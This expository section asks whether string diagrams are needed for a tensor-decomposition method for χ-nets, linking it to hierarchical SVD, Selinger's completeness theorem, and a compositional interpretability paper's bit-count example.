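### Were the diagrams necessary?

Dooms and colleagues present their algorithm with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for tensors and lines for the indices they share. Unfolding a three-layer χ-net gives 16 boxes, and computing a Gram matrix joins them to 16 mirror images. The diagram makes it easy to see that most of the boxes cancel in pairs.

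The results don't depend on the drawings, though, because the Gram matrices follow from the sum of γₖFₖ², which uses only symmetric matrices and their squares. ODT also adapts an older method, the hierarchical singular value decomposition, and *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) does the same kind of calculation in ordinary matrix notation. It starts from perpendicular bases, computes matrices from the top of a tree downwards, takes their eigenvectors and then truncates. *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (2018) also combines orthogonalisation with the eigenvectors of Gram matrices. The calculation is easier for a χ-net because all copies of a layer are identical, so one decomposition works for all of them.

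A theorem in Selinger (2012), *Finite dimensional Hilbert spaces are complete for dagger compact closed categories*, gives a general reason to expect this. It states that an equation follows from the standard rules for such diagrams exactly when it holds in finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, where the boxes are matrices and tensors. Any equation proved with diagrams is therefore also true when written out with indices, and every general identity can be proved with diagrams. The theorem doesn't cover copying an input, which isn't a linear operation, but unfolding the network removes the need for it by giving each copy its own line.

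In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat a diagram as the formal structure of an explanation and propose searching for another diagram that describes the same function in fewer bits. They warn that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand, but prove that shortening it helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models whose parts people find simpler. The paper is theoretical and analyses no trained network.

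Its worked example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. Describing the classifier as one large matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts reduces this to 1,824, and removing an unnecessary link between the animal and colour parts reduces it further to 1,744. These totals include bits for every box and line in the diagram. Counting only the weights (256, 208 and 200 numbers) gives the same ranking, so in this example including the diagram doesn't change which description is best.
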